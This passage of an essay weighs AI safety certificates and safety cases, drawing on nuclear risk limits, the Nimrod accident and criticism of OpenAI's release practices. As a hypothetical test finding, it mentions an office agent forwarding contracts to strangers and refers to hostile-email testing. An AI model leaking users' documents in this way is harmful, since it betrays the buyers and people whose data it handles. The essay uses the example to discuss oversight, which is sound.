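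The reply is correct about the door, but a certificate concerns how much confidence people can justify, and a standard matters a great deal for that. Still, "meaningless" goes too far, because some test results are informative without a standard. If testers find that the agent forwards contracts to strangers, the buyer has learned something important. The lack of a standard mostly affects good results, because nobody has settled how much favorable evidence is enough.

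Khlaaf and Myers West ask who should decide how much risk is acceptable. They describe how Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the ordinary risks of life, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ended with estimating the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over the decision as well. In their view, the companies have stripped terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" of their engineering meaning, and so weakened limits that already protect the public. They are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure.

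A certificate that states the issuer's doubts could do the same damage. Issuing it suggests that a 10 per cent doubt is tolerable, and the frank wording may make that judgement look like modesty. The issuer can avoid this by reporting the doubt and leaving the decision to whoever bears the risk. The buyer bears most of the risk of leaked contracts, but the public bears the risk of an attack on a power grid, and neither the issuer nor the buyer has any right to accept that risk on the public's behalf. Starr's kind of limit also needs a risk estimate to compare with it, and nobody can yet give one for most AI systems, which is a reason to refuse the certificate for critical infrastructure.

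Defenders of safety cases value them because they make someone explain the decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the view that developers should be able to say why they think their systems are safe enough. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the fire at the Windscale reactor. Regulators set the goals, and operators had to argue openly that they met them, so others could review and challenge the argument. In DeepMind's case, outsiders found the weak premise because the company had written it down, which shows that this kind of review can work for AI.

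Habli and colleagues admit that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and that organisations adopt them largely because they seem sensible. They also acknowledge the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, when leaking fuel caught fire and fourteen people died. A review later criticised the aircraft's safety case, which had become a paper exercise. The engineers who wrote it had left many hazards open or unclassified, but their work was still accepted as complete. Recording a doubt does no good if nobody is responsible for acting on it, so the office agent's certificate can't be renewed without the hostile-email results.

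Another objection to provisional certificates is that they are a form of trial and error. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned, criticised the company's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wants protections closer to those of aviation and nuclear power, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. A provisional certificate is defensible only if it limits who can get hurt before an error appears, which it does not do if the seller gives the office agent to every customer at once and repairs it after each leak.
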